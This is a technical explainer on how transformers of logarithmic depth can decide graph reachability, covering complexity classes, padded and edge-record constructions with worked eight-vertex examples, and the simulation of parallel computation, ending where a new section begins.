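# Graph connectivity in logarithmically many transformer layers

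## Graph connectivity and the parts of a transformer

Graph connectivity, or reachability, is the problem of deciding whether a network of points and links contains a route from one chosen point to another. A transformer, the type of neural network behind current large language models, passes its input through a stack of layers. A number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the route's length is enough to solve the problem, so a route twice as long needs only a constant number of extra layers. Following one link per layer would require twice as many layers.

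Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, mention network security, routing and chip design as applications of graph connectivity, but for language models they emphasize multi-step reasoning. If each known fact is an implication from one statement to another, a conclusion follows from a premise when a path of facts leads from the premise to the conclusion.

### Graphs and how to write them down

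A graph consists of vertices and edges that join pairs of vertices. Edges can be followed in only one direction in a directed graph, and in either direction in an undirected graph. A path is a sequence of edges in which each edge starts where the previous one ended, and its length is the number of edges. Reachability is the problem of deciding whether a graph has a path from a start vertex s to a target vertex t.

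In a graph with vertices A, B, C and D and directed edges A→B, B→C and C→D, D is reachable from A, but A is not reachable from D. If the edges were undirected, each would be reachable from the other. The distance between two vertices is the number of edges in the shortest path between them. The diameter of a graph is the greatest distance between any two connected vertices. Here it is 3, the distance from A to D, and adding an edge A→C would lower it to 2.

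A transformer reads a sequence, so a graph has to be written as one. An edge list gives the two ends of each edge in turn, such as A B, B C, C D. An adjacency matrix has a row and a column for every vertex, with a 1 where an edge leads from the row's vertex to the column's vertex and a 0 elsewhere. Written row by row, the matrix for these three edges is 0100 0010 0001 0000. The matrix of an undirected graph is symmetric.

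Li and Lee (2022) point out in *On the Problem of Undirected st-connectivity* that programs with very little memory can convert one common graph format into another, so the choice of format does not affect how hard the problem is in the classical sense. But it does affect the length of the input. A graph with 1,000 vertices and 2,000 edges takes about 4,000 vertex names as an edge list and a million entries as an adjacency matrix.

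### Tokens, attention and the residual stream

A transformer's input is a sequence of tokens. In the graph problems, a token might be a vertex name, a whole edge or a single matrix entry. The transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position in the sequence. Each layer then computes an update for each token's vector and adds it to the vector. The running sum at a token is its residual stream. Because layers only add, old contents remain until a later layer adds their negative, and formal constructions devote considerable space to handling this.

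A layer has two parts. The feedforward part works on each token separately. Attention is the only part that moves information between tokens, so any search through a graph has to go through it. From each token's vector the attention step computes three shorter vectors by multiplying with learned matrices: a query, which encodes what to look for; a key, which encodes what the token can be found under; and a value, which is what the token hands over. For token i, the step compares its query with the key of every token j, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and returns the weighted average of the values:

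$$a_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j)}{\sum_{m}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m)}$$

Practical models also divide the scores by a constant, which makes no difference here.

Suppose each vertex in the four-vertex chain is a token with a twelve-coordinate vector. Four coordinates mark the vertex itself, four mark the next vertex along the chain, and four are blank. Token A starts as (1,0,0,0 | 0,1,0,0 | 0,0,0,0). The key is the first block, the value is the second block, and the query is four times the second block. Token A's query is then (0,4,0,0), and its scores against the keys of A, B, C and D are 0, 4, 0 and 0. Since exp(4) is about 54.6 and exp(0) is 1, token B gets a weight of 54.6/57.6, or about 0.948, and each of the others gets about 0.017. The values of tokens A, B and C mark B, C and D, and token D's value is zero, so the weighted average is (0, 0.017, 0.948,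 0.017). The layer writes this average into token A's blank block, which now approximately marks C, the vertex two steps ahead.

A larger multiplier reduces the noise, so with 10 instead of 4, B's weight is above 0.9998. Theorists often take this to the limit and assume that all the weight falls on the highest-scoring token, or is split equally among the tokens that tie for highest. Merrill and Sabharwal make this assumption too. A layer normally runs several of these attention steps, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices.

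### What a transformer can spend

Depth is the number of layers the model applies in one forward pass, which is one run of the input through the model to produce one output token. An ordinary transformer has a fixed depth. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so its depth can grow with the input while its weights stay the same.

Width is the number of coordinates in each token's vector, twelve in the example. Precision is the number of bits for each coordinate. Their product limits how much information a token can carry from one layer to the next. These terms are not standard. In their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) use "width" for the product of vector length, number of heads and bits of precision, and Merrill and Sabharwal also include extra blank tokens in width.

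The theoretical power of a transformer depends on its numerical precision. An attention head that averages evenly over n tokens has to represent the weight 1/n, and with a constant number of bits, that weight rounds to zero once n is large enough. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that constant precision drastically reduces the power of a fixed-depth transformer, and that the usual choice is a number of bits proportional to log n. For an input of a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20.

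Padding tokens are blank tokens appended to the input. They pass through every layer like the other tokens, so the network can store intermediate results in them. They add computation and memory without adding sequential steps. In a chain of thought, by contrast, the model writes intermediate tokens one after another and reads them back before it answers, and each token requires another forward pass.

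The last distinction is which tokens a head can read. Under unmasked attention, every token can read every other. Under causal attention, a token can read only itself and the tokens before it, as in models that generate text, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. If the edge A→B comes before B→C in a causal model's input, the token for B→C can read the one for A→B, but not the reverse. Tokens at the end, including padding, can read the whole graph. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that unmasked models are provably stronger at recognising patterns than causal models without a chain of thought. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for connectivity uses both kinds of head, so it doesn't quite match the architecture of deployed language models.

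### The expectation of one edge per layer

The guess that depth must match path length comes from message passing, a familiar way of computing on graphs. In each round, every vertex receives the records of its direct neighbours and merges them into its own. After L rounds, a vertex's record covers the vertices at most L edges away. If a transformer layer performed one round, L layers could follow a path of at most L edges. The horizon of a 32-layer model, meaning the length of the longest path it can detect in one forward pass, would be 32.

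Attention avoids this limit because a token can read from any other token in its view, even if no edge joins their vertices. The other token may already hold information about a long stretch of path, so a single step can join two long stretches into one twice as long.

### Five complexity classes

Constructing a network is enough to show that few layers suffice. Arguing that even fewer would fail requires a measure of how hard reachability is, so computer scientists sort problems into classes by the resources that are enough to solve them. The two kinds of machine used here are circuits and ordinary step-by-step computers with very little working memory. A circuit is a network of logic gates. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. In a threshold circuit, gates may have any number of inputs, and besides AND, OR and NOT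 gates there may be majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Throughout, n is the size of the input, and "polynomial" means at most some fixed power of n.

| Class | Which problems belong to it |
|---|---|
| TC0 | Threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size solve them |
| NC1 | Circuits of logarithmic depth and polynomial size solve them, with at most two inputs per gate |
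| L | A deterministic machine solves them with memory proportional to log n |
| NL | A machine with the same memory solves them if it may also guess; the answer is yes when some run of guesses succeeds |
| TC1 | Threshold circuits of logarithmic depth and polynomial size solve them |

The known order is

$$\mathrm{TC}^0\subseteq \mathrm{NC}^1\subseteq \mathrm{L}\subseteq \mathrm{NL}\subseteq \mathrm{TC}^1,$$

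provided that a simple procedure can generate the circuit for each input length. Layers correspond roughly to circuit depth. Transformers with fixed depth and logarithmic precision stay within TC0, and those of logarithmic depth within TC1, which is why the first kind should fail at reachability and the second need not.

Nobody has proved that any of these inclusions is strict. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta listed even TC0 = P as an open possibility. In November, Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, which separates two classes of polynomials by how many additions and multiplications they need. But the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional classes.

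### Where reachability falls

Logarithmic memory can hold a few vertex names, each about 20 bits long in a graph with a million vertices. The textbook search needs far more, a million bits, because it marks every vertex it has visited.

Directed reachability is easy for a machine that can guess. The machine stores the current vertex and a step counter, guesses the next edge, and accepts if it reaches t within n steps, where n is now the number of vertices. This puts directed reachability in NL. It is also complete for NL, meaning that every problem in NL can be translated into it with little computation. The possible states of the guessing machine become vertices, its possible steps become edges, and the machine can answer yes exactly when a path leads from the starting state to an accepting one. A method that solved directed reachability in TC0 would therefore put all of NL in TC0.

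Undirected reachability is complete for L, and this took much longer to establish. According to Li and Lee's history, Savitch's 1970 method needed memory of order log² n, a randomised algorithm of 1979 needed only log n, and deterministic algorithms came gradually closer to log n until Omer Reingold reached it in a 2008 paper. His algorithm reshapes the graph so that every connected part has a small diameter, alternating two operations a logarithmic number of times. Powering replaces paths of eight edges with single edges, which shortens distances but multiplies the edges at each vertex. The zig-zag product with a small fixed graph then brings the number of edges per vertex back down while roughly preserving how well connected the graph is. At the end, any two connected vertices are O(log n) edges apart, and each vertex has a constant number of edges. The machine can then try every route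 of that length in O(log n) memory, because each step takes a constant number of bits to store.

In October 2026 OpenAI proved that L = RL = BPL, which means that coin flips give a machine with logarithmic memory no extra power. Together with the randomised algorithm of 1979, this gives a second proof of Reingold's theorem that undirected reachability is in L. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists L = RL = BPL among the company's results, and Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) links to a formal version for the proof checker Lean. Directed reachability is in L only if L = NL, which remains an open question.

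Machine-learning papers sometimes conflate directed and undirected reachability. Merrill and Sabharwal introduce the problem without saying whether the graph is directed and call it complete for logarithmic space, citing Reingold; some pages later they correctly call the directed problem NL-complete. This does not affect their construction, which handles both kinds of graph, but the distinction matters for impossibility arguments. Concluding that fixed depth fails on undirected graphs requires assuming that TC0 differs from L, while for directed graphs it is enough to assume that TC0 differs from NL, which is a weaker assumption because NL contains L.

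### Expressible, learnable, learned

A function is expressible by a network of a given size if some setting of the network's weights computes it. It is learnable if training on examples, starting from random weights, finds such a setting. A method is learned if a particular trained model actually uses it internally. These claims are easy to conflate when discussing results about transformers and graphs, but each needs its own evidence.

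Merrill and Sabharwal prove their connectivity theorem by constructing the weights, so it shows what a transformer can express. Their training experiments used a different task, tracking the combined effect of a long sequence of permutations of five objects. They trained models with 6 to 24 layers on sequences of up to 1,024 tokens, took the best of several runs at each depth, and recorded how far into a sequence the model stayed at least 95 percent accurate. Doubling that length required about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 layers per doubling of their hand-built network. This is good evidence that logarithmic depth is learnable for permutations, but the experiments did not test graph connectivity. The paper describes the models as having learned a construction with a comparable depth coefficient, but two quite different algorithms can use the same number of layers, and distinguishing them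 requires measuring what the tokens hold from layer to layer.

Expressibility results also cover every graph up to a given size, whereas a training experiment samples graphs from some distribution. A model too shallow to solve all graphs may still solve nearly all of its test set, for instance if most test graphs have short paths.

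## Doubling path length with each block of layers

The procedure for joining two stretches of path into one is older than neural networks. Take the adjacency matrix of a graph with n vertices, put a 1 in every diagonal entry so that each vertex counts as reaching itself, and call the result M. The Boolean square of M has the entries

$$(M^2)_{ij}=\bigvee_{k=1}^{n}\left(M_{ik}\wedge M_{kj}\right),$$

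where ∧ stands for AND and ∨ for OR over all vertices k. An entry is 1 exactly when some vertex k is at most one edge away from i and j is at most one edge away from k, so M² marks every pair with a path of at most two edges. Squaring M² extends the limit to four edges, and squaring once more extends it to eight. A path that visits no vertex twice has at most n − 1 edges, so ⌈log₂ n⌉ squarings settle reachability for all n² pairs at once. Without the ones on the diagonal, the square would mark only pairs with a route of exactly two edges, and direct neighbours could drop out of the table.

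Savitch's 1970 method applies the same idea recursively. To test for a path of at most 2k edges from s to t, the machine tries every vertex u as a midpoint and tests for paths of at most k edges from s to u and from u to t. The recursion is about log₂ n levels deep, and each level stores a few vertex names of log₂ n bits, so the method needs memory of order log² n. Because the machine keeps no table of earlier answers, it has to recompute them, which can take around n^(log₂ n) steps, or 10³⁰ for a thousand vertices. Repeated squaring keeps every answer in a table of n² bits and needs only n³ ANDs per squaring.

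Parallel computing uses a version of this for linked lists, in which every item points to the next. Each time all items simultaneously replace their pointers with those of the items they point to, the number of steps each pointer covers doubles. James Wyllie used this in a 1979 thesis to find each item's distance from the end of a list in logarithmic time, and parallel graph algorithms had used it a few years earlier. Textbooks call it pointer jumping or path doubling. A list needs only one pointer per item because each item has at most one next item. In a graph with branches, many vertices can be two steps ahead, so an algorithm has to keep a whole row of the matrix for each vertex.

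A circuit does one squaring in two steps. First, n³ AND gates each combine two entries, then n² OR gates each combine n of the results. If gates could have only two inputs, each OR would become a tree of depth log₂ n, and the whole computation would have depth of order log² n. Attention avoids this because a head can average over any number of tokens in one layer. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that logarithmically many transformer layers are therefore enough for connectivity, whereas logarithmic-depth circuits of two-input gates are not, unless NC1 = NL.

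### The connectivity theorem

Merrill and Sabharwal implement the AND step and the OR step in two transformer layers. Their theorem describes a transformer with 17 initial layers, a block of 2 layers repeated ⌈log₂ n⌉ times, and 1 final layer. It decides whether a path leads from vertex s to vertex t in any directed or undirected graph on n vertices, given the graph's adjacency matrix, s and t, and n³ padding tokens. The weights are the same for every n.

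The proof uses two families of yes/no statements. B_ℓ(i, j) states that the graph has a path of at most 2^ℓ edges from i to j. C_{ℓ+1}(i, k, j) states that it has such paths both from i to k and from k to j. With A for the adjacency matrix, the network computes

$$\begin{aligned}
B_0(i,j)&\iff A(i,j)\ \lor\ i=j\\
C_{\ell+1}(i,k,j)&\iff B_\ell(i,k)\land B_\ell(k,j)\\
B_{\ell+1}(i,j)&\iff \exists k:\ C_{\ell+1}(i,k,j)
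\end{aligned}$$

Correctness follows by induction on ℓ. B₀(i, j) is true exactly when there is a path of zero or one edge from i to j. Suppose B_ℓ is correct. If some C_{ℓ+1}(i, k, j) is true, joining the two paths at k gives a path of at most 2^{ℓ+1} edges. Conversely, any path of at most 2^{ℓ+1} edges from i to j has a vertex k near its middle with at most 2^ℓ edges on either side, so C_{ℓ+1}(i, k, j) is true. For a path of zero or one edge, k can be an endpoint because every vertex counts as reaching itself.

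### Fetching two values, then checking every midpoint

The input consists of the n² matrix entries row by row, then n³ blank padding tokens, then s copies of one marker and t copies of another. For eight vertices with s = 1 and t = 8, that makes 64 + 512 + 1 + 8 = 585 tokens. The matrix token for row i and column j stores B(i, j), and the padding token for each triple (i, k, j) stores C(i, k, j).

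Suppose every token already holds its own coordinates. The network writes an integer z as the vector (z, 1, −z, −1) and scales it to unit length. The negative copies make the entries average to zero, so layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean and rescales, affects only the length. Two of these unit vectors have a dot product of 1 if they encode the same integer and less than 1 otherwise. If a query contains the vectors for i and k, and each matrix token's key contains the vectors for its row and column, the dot product of query and key reaches its maximum of 2 only at the token for row i and column k.

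In the first layer of the repeated block, every padding token uses two heads of this kind. One fetches B_ℓ(i, k) from the matrix tokens and the other fetches B_ℓ(k, j). The feedforward part computes their AND, which is C_{ℓ+1}(i, k, j). The layer overwrites the old value by adding the new value minus the old one.

In the second layer of the block, information flows the other way. The matrix token for (i, j) sends out a query with the vectors for i and j, and the padding tokens' keys contain their first and last coordinates but not the middle one. So n padding tokens, one for each possible midpoint k, tie for the highest score. Hard attention splits its weight equally among them and returns

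$$h=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n} C_{\ell+1}(i,k,j),$$

the fraction of midpoints that work. If none works, h is 0, and if at least one does, h is 1/n or more. The layer subtracts 1/(2n) and uses the sign of the result to set B_{ℓ+1}(i, j) to 1 or 0. This is the OR over all midpoints, and it takes one layer no matter how many there are.

### The other eighteen layers

Most of the initial layers compute each token's position, which must happen while the network runs because the weights do not depend on n. In layer 1, a head that attends equally to all N tokens, with value 1 at matrix tokens and 0 elsewhere, returns n²/N, and similar heads return 1/N, n³/N, s/N and t/N. Normalising two numbers as a pair preserves their ratio, so storing n³/N next to n²/N amounts to storing n. For eight vertices, the two values are 512/585 and 64/585, and their ratio is 8. The network would compute the wrong n if the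 input had the wrong number of padding tokens.

The next 15 layers compute the coordinates by division. Counting tokens, rows and columns from 0, matrix token 28 of an eight-vertex graph is in row 3 and column 4, since 28 = 3·8 + 4, so it records the edge from vertex 4 to vertex 5. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that seven layers can find such a quotient and remainder. In the first layer, each position p searches for a position equal to p/8 and finds one only if p is a multiple of 8, so position 24 finds position 3. In the second, each position copies the quotient from the nearest multiple at or before it, so position 28 gets the 3 from position 24. The next three layers count the positions since that multiple to get the remainder, 4. The sixth lets a token look up the result for any number up to its own position, and the seventh clears the intermediate values. A padding token has three coordinates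 and has to divide twice, which accounts for 14 of the 15 layers.

Division is also why the transformer needs an unusual mix of causal and unmasked attention heads. Copying from the nearest earlier multiple relies on causal attention, which prevents a token from attending to later multiples. But the matrix tokens need unmasked attention because they must attend to the padding tokens, which come after them.

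Layer 17 sets B₀, and it is the first to use the edges. After the repeated block has run ⌈log₂ n⌉ times, the final layer sends a query for the pair (s, t) from the last token and returns the B value there. The total is

$$17+2\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+1=18+2\lceil\log_2 n\rceil .$$

Doubling the number of vertices adds two layers. The horizon after ℓ rounds is 2^ℓ edges. A 32-layer network has room for seven rounds, so its horizon is 128 edges. The doubling step does not depend on how many edges the graph has or how much it branches.

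The proof has some slips that do not affect the result. The appendix describes layer 17 as requiring both an edge and i = j, but the definition requires only one. The appendix also numbers the repeated layers as if eight layers came before them instead of 17.

*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), a follow-up by the same two researchers, extends the theorem to every problem in NL. Logarithmic depth and polynomial padding are still enough, because a padded transformer of fixed depth can translate any such problem into directed connectivity.

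### A chain of eight vertices

In the directed chain 1→2→3→…→8, the distance from s = 1 to t = 8 is 7, so three doublings suffice and the network has 18 + 2·3 = 24 layers. The table shows how the values change through these layers.

| Stage | Layers | Longest path covered | True triples C, of 512 | True pairs B, of 64 | Vertices marked as reachable from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 17 | 1 edge | none yet | 15 | 1, 2 |
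| Doubling 1 | 18, 19 | 2 edges | 28 | 21 | 1 to 3 |
| Doubling 2 | 20, 21 | 4 edges | 54 | 30 | 1 to 5 |
| Doubling 3 | 22, 23 | 8 edges | 100 | 36 | 1 to 8 |

B₀ is true for the eight pairs (i, i) and the seven edges. The first doubling adds the six pairs at distance 2, from (1, 3) to (6, 8), each with exactly one working midpoint, such as vertex 2 for (1, 3). The second doubling adds the nine pairs at distance 3 or 4. For (1, 5), only vertex 3 works as a midpoint, because vertex 2 is three edges from 5 and vertex 4 is three edges from 1. The third doubling adds the last six pairs, at distances 5, 6 and 7.

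The pair (1, 8) becomes true in the third doubling. Eight padding tokens have 1 as their first coordinate and 8 as their last. B₂ covers paths of up to four edges, so a midpoint must be within four edges of both 1 and 8. Only vertices 4 and 5 qualify. The average over the eight tokens is 2/8 = 0.25, which is above the threshold of 1/16, so B₃(1, 8) becomes 1. Layer 24 reads this value, and the answer is yes.

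Deleting the edge 4→5 changes only one input token, matrix token 28, which becomes 0. B₀ is then true for 14 pairs, B₁ for 18 and B₂ for 20, which are all the forward pairs within 1 to 4 and within 5 to 8. In the third doubling, a midpoint for (1, 8) would have to be reachable from 1 and lead to 8. Only vertices 1 to 4 are reachable from 1, and only 5 to 8 lead to 8. No vertex is in both groups, so all eight tokens store 0, the average is 0 and B₃(1, 8) stays false. The third doubling changes no B value, because the table already contained every path in the graph.

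With only two doublings, B₂(1, 8) would be false in both graphs, so the network would output "no" for both. A "no" rules out a path only if the horizon is at least as long as the longest path that might matter. The same argument applies to an undirected chain, except that each pair becomes true in both directions and deleting the edge sets two matrix entries to 0.

### A set of vertices in every edge record

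Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, double path lengths without padding tokens. Their input lists each edge u→v as three tokens: the source u, the destination v and an edge marker. The destination token records the edge in a long vector, which has room for the names of u and v and for two memories. Each memory is a list of n counts, one per vertex, and contains the vertices whose counts are positive. The source memory collects vertices reachable from u, and the child memory collects those reachable from v.

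Layer 1 copies the name of u from the preceding token into the record. In layer 2, the record for u→v gathers the destinations of all edges that start at u and adds them to its source memory, which until then contains only u. The child memory does the same for v. Both now cover everything within one edge. Each further layer except the last then updates the source memory S of every record e by

$$S_e \;\leftarrow\; S_e+\sum_{f=(a\to b)} S_e[a]\,S_f .$$

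The sum runs over all edge records f, and S_e[a] is the count for vertex a in the memory of e. Attention computes this sum if the query is the memory S_e, the key is the name of the vertex where f starts, and the value is the memory S_f. The dot product of query and key is then S_e[a], so only records that start at a vertex already in the memory of e contribute to the sum. A parallel head updates the child memory in the same way.

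On the eight-vertex chain, the source memory of the record for 1→2 develops as follows:

- after layer 2: (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)
- after layer 3: (2, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)
- after layer 4: (6, 15, 14, 6, 1, 0, 0, 0)

After layer 5, all eight counts are positive. The vertices with positive counts are the same as in row 1 of the table above, and their number grows from two to three, five and then eight.

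Suppose that every source memory contains exactly the vertices within r edges of its source, and let u be the source of record e. After one update, the memory of e contains exactly the vertices within 2r edges of u. The update cannot add a vertex farther away, because each term joins a path of at most r edges from u to some vertex a with a path of at most r edges from a. To show that no vertex within 2r edges is missed, take a vertex z whose shortest path from u has more than r edges but at most 2r, and let a be the vertex r edges along that path. The memory of e already contains a. The rest of the path has at least one edge, so some record f starts at a, and it has at most r edges, so the memory of f contains z. Both S_e[a] and S_f[z] are therefore positive, and their product adds z to the memory of e. Vertices within r edges of u stay there because the residual stream keeps the old counts.

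The network splits the path at a vertex already in memory, so it does not need to search for a midpoint. It follows all candidates at once and adds the results. Multiplication replaces AND, addition replaces OR, and a single attention step does both. This is why each doubling takes one layer here and two in Merrill and Sabharwal's network.

With k layers in total, k − 3 of them double the radius, so the memories end up covering 2^(k−3) edges. The final layer checks which of the current vertex's outgoing edges lead to a child whose memory contains the target. The step to the child adds one edge, and the horizon is

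$$1+2^{\,k-3}.$$

Three layers give a horizon of 2, and each extra layer roughly doubles it. The chain of eight needs six layers because vertex 8 is six edges from vertex 2 and the child memory must cover radius 8. The network's output is the next vertex to visit in a depth-first search with look-ahead. Its last layer also computes an exact 1 or 0 for each unvisited child of the current vertex, so a different readout could answer the yes/no question.

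Ma and Sojoudi give Lean 4 proofs of all their theoretical results. A proof checker like Lean would have rejected a proof with "both" in place of "either".

The width is proportional to the number of vertices, but the number of bits per coordinate grows with depth. Each count is the number of ways to assemble a route, and each update roughly squares it. In the example above, the largest count in the record for 1→2 goes from 1 to 3, then 15, then 498. Ma and Sojoudi bound the precision by a multiple of 2^(k−3) log n bits, where the factor 2^(k−3) is proportional to the horizon. For a fixed k, this is logarithmic in n, as the theorem states. If k grows so that the horizon covers a whole chain of n vertices, the bound rises to the order of n log n bits per coordinate. Their simplified layers have no separate feedforward part, but an ordinary one could prevent this growth by subtracting max(0,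 x − 1) from each count x, which leaves 0 unchanged and reduces every positive count to 1.

### One token per pair or one long vector per record

Both networks compute the same matrix powers, but one gives each pair of vertices its own token with a single yes/no value, while the other packs a whole row of the matrix into one vector. In the table, n is the number of vertices and m is the number of edges. The vector length for edge records comes from adding up the block lengths in Ma and Sojoudi's layout.

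| | One token per pair | One vector per edge record |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the input | n³ + n² + s + t | 3m + 4 |
| Numbers per token | a constant | 19n + 5 |
| Layers per doubling | 2 | 1 |
| Other layers | 18 | 3 |
| Layers for the chain of eight | 24 | 6 |
| Same weights for every n | yes | no |

For a graph with 1,000 vertices and 2,000 edges, the pair scheme needs just over a billion tokens and 38 layers. The record scheme covers every possible path in 13 layers. It needs 6,004 tokens, each with a vector of 19,005 numbers, or about 114 million numbers in total.

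The advantage depends on the graph being sparse. If nearly every vertex has an edge to every other, m is close to n², and n² records with vectors of length proportional to n again hold on the order of n³ numbers. Much of that is repetition, since all edges that leave the same vertex carry identical source memories. In the pair scheme, the table of answers needs only n² tokens, and the n³ padding tokens store the results of the midpoint tests. Ordinary attention compares every token with every other, so n³ tokens require about n⁶ comparisons per head, although the squaring itself needs only n³ ANDs.

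To share weights across graph sizes, the pair scheme uses 16 of its 17 initial layers only to measure n and compute coordinates. The record scheme doesn't need these layers because each vertex has its own coordinate in every vector, but this means a network built for 1,000 vertices has no coordinate for vertex 1,001.

### What the proofs assume

Merrill and Sabharwal's construction relies heavily on hard attention because the right token's score can be only slightly higher than its neighbour's. The unit vectors for 4 and 5 have a dot product of 21/√442, or about 0.9989, so the margin is about 0.001. For vertices 999 and 1,000, it is about 5 × 10⁻¹³. Ordinary softmax attention would have to multiply the scores by more than ten trillion to tell these two vertices apart reliably. Representing the margin takes about 41 binary places, which is consistent with the assumption that numbers have a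 constant times log n bits. Unlike standard transformers, the architecture also has a learned mask that selects which coordinates each layer reads before normalising them.

Depth alone is not enough for the guarantee, because the input must also include exactly n³ padding tokens. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, make the same point about another construction, in which a looped transformer reproduces m steps of a chain of thought in m iterations but also uses m extra token positions and a wider vector. They recommend varying the number of iterations and the workspace separately in experiments.

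Ma and Sojoudi's construction needs neither hard attention nor padding. Its first layer uses softmax, and all later layers use linear attention, which takes the raw dot products as weights without exponentiating them or making them sum to 1. Language models in common use, by contrast, mostly rely on softmax. The attention is unmasked, so a record can attend to edges that come later in the list, and the input embeddings include a signal that repeats every three tokens to help identify the edge records.

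Some of these assumptions can be relaxed. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) prove that a constant number of bits per coordinate is enough for connectivity if the width grows with log n, and that softmax attention can replace hard attention if its sharpness may depend on input length. Fixed-depth transformers with constant precision cannot do the division that finds a token's coordinates, so the position encodings supply the results in this version.

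## Connectivity and shortest paths with narrow token vectors

Merrill and Sabharwal's network needs n³ padding tokens, and Ma and Sojoudi's needs vectors many times longer than the list of vertices. Neither is necessary for undirected connectivity. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved that O(log D) layers are enough to find the connected components of a graph when each component has diameter at most D. Their transformer uses no padding, and its width is of order N^ε, where N is the number of input tokens and ε can be any constant between 0 and 1. They showed how a transformer can run algorithms written for clusters of computers, then applied this to an existing connectivity algorithm of that kind.

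### Machines, memory and rounds

Massively parallel computation (MPC) is a theoretical model of frameworks such as MapReduce, which spread a large input over many computers. The input has n words of about log n bits each. Every machine has a local memory of s words, where s is of order n^δ for some δ below 1, so no machine can hold the whole input. In each round of the computation, a machine computes any function of its memory and sends messages to machines of its choice. It may send at most s words and receive at most s words, and what it receives becomes its memory for the next round. An algorithm's complexity is its number of rounds, regardless of how much local computation the machines do.

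If the input is a million words long and s = 100, it has to be split across at least 10,000 machines, and no single machine can hold all the edges of a vertex that has 5,000 of them.

A transformer has a similar structure. A token's vector plays the role of a machine's memory, the feedforward part does the local computation, and attention does the communication. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky turn this into a theorem: for any deterministic MPC algorithm with R rounds, local memory n^δ and total memory n^(1+γ), where γ is smaller than δ, some transformer with R + 1 layers computes the same output. It has one token per input word, O(log log n) heads per layer and width

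$$m=O(n^{4\delta}\log n).$$

There are fewer machines than tokens because γ is smaller than δ, so each machine gets its own token. The first layer collects the input words at these tokens, the next R − 1 layers carry out exchanges between machines, and the last layer spreads the output over the sequence.

The theorem assumes that the functions producing queries, keys and values can be arbitrary and can differ between positions, so they can perform a machine's local computation however complicated it is. Merrill and Sabharwal's network, by contrast, uses one fixed set of ordinary weights for every n.

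### Delivering messages by averaging

An MPC machine receives each message intact, but a transformer token receives a weighted average of vectors, so the main task in the proof is to recover the separate messages from that average. By the routing lemma, one layer with a single head can do this if no token sends or receives more than s messages.

Every token gets a code vector with O(s log N) coordinates, chosen so that different codes are nearly perpendicular. A token's query is its own code. A sender's key has the same high dot product with the code of each of its recipients and a clearly lower one with every other code. After scaling, softmax divides a recipient's attention equally among the tokens that have a message for it, so the recipient gets the average of their value vectors.

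Two problems remain. If a recipient gets the messages 5 and 9, attention averages them to 7, from which it can recover neither. Each sender also has only one value vector, so a recipient gets messages meant for others. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky solve both problems by dividing the value vector into slots and writing each message into several of them. Each filled slot holds the message, the sender's name, the recipient's name and a flag set to 1, while empty slots hold zeros.

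Suppose token 1 sends 5 to token 2, while token 3 sends 9 to token 2 and 7 to token 4. With four slots, token 2 might receive the following:

| Slot | From token 1 | From token 3 | Average message | Average recipient | Average flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 for token 2 | empty | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 5 for token 2 | 9 for token 2 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | empty | 9 for token 2 | 4.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
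| 4 | empty | 7 for token 4 | 3.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

The smallest nonzero flag is 0.5, so the average covers two senders, and token 2 multiplies everything by 2. Slots 1, 3 and 4 then have a flag of 1, so exactly one sender used each. Slots 1 and 3 contain 5 and 9, both addressed to token 2. Slot 4 contains 7, addressed to token 4, so token 2 ignores it. Slot 2 has a flag of 2 because two messages collided there, so token 2 discards it.

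This works only if every message has at least one slot to itself. A token receives messages from at most s senders, and each of them sends at most s messages, so up to s² messages can collide. A fixed table of zeros and ones determines which slots each pair of sender and recipient may use. If each entry is 1 with probability 1/(s² + 1), a given slot isolates a given message with probability roughly 1/(e·s²), so one message needs about e·s² slots on average. But the same table has to work for every set of s² messages, and there are about N^(2s²) such sets. Making failure unlikely enough to cover all of them takes another factor of order s² log N. The total is of order s⁴ log N slots, which gives the exponent 4δ in the theorem.

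Messages can also differ in length, so the proof sorts them into size classes with limits of 2, 16, 8,192 and so on, and gives each class its own head. This keeps the width at order s⁴ log N, whereas reserving s words for each message would raise it to order s⁵ log N.

For a million tokens and s = 10, the bound in the proof requires 3.3 million slots, more than there are tokens. At that width the theorem is trivial, because a single vector could hold the entire input and one arbitrary feedforward function could compute the answer. The width is sublinear only if δ is below 1/4 and the input is long enough to outweigh the constants.

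Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms*, removed the fourth power. They route each message in stages, first to some machine in the right large group, then to one in the right smaller group, until it reaches its destination. This way, each machine exchanges messages with only a few others in any one round, so few messages compete for slots. For local memory n^δ, width n^δ′ is enough for any δ′ above δ. The depth is still proportional to R, but the constant grows roughly in proportion to 1/(δ′ − δ)².

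Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Fast attention mechanisms* that routing does not depend on comparing every token with every other, although Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky had suspected that it might. In their attention mechanism, a token reads only tokens whose keys fall into the same hash buckets as its query, so attention takes less than quadratic time. Transformers with this mechanism still simulate R rounds in O(R) layers at nearly the same width.

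### Components in a number of rounds that depends on the diameter

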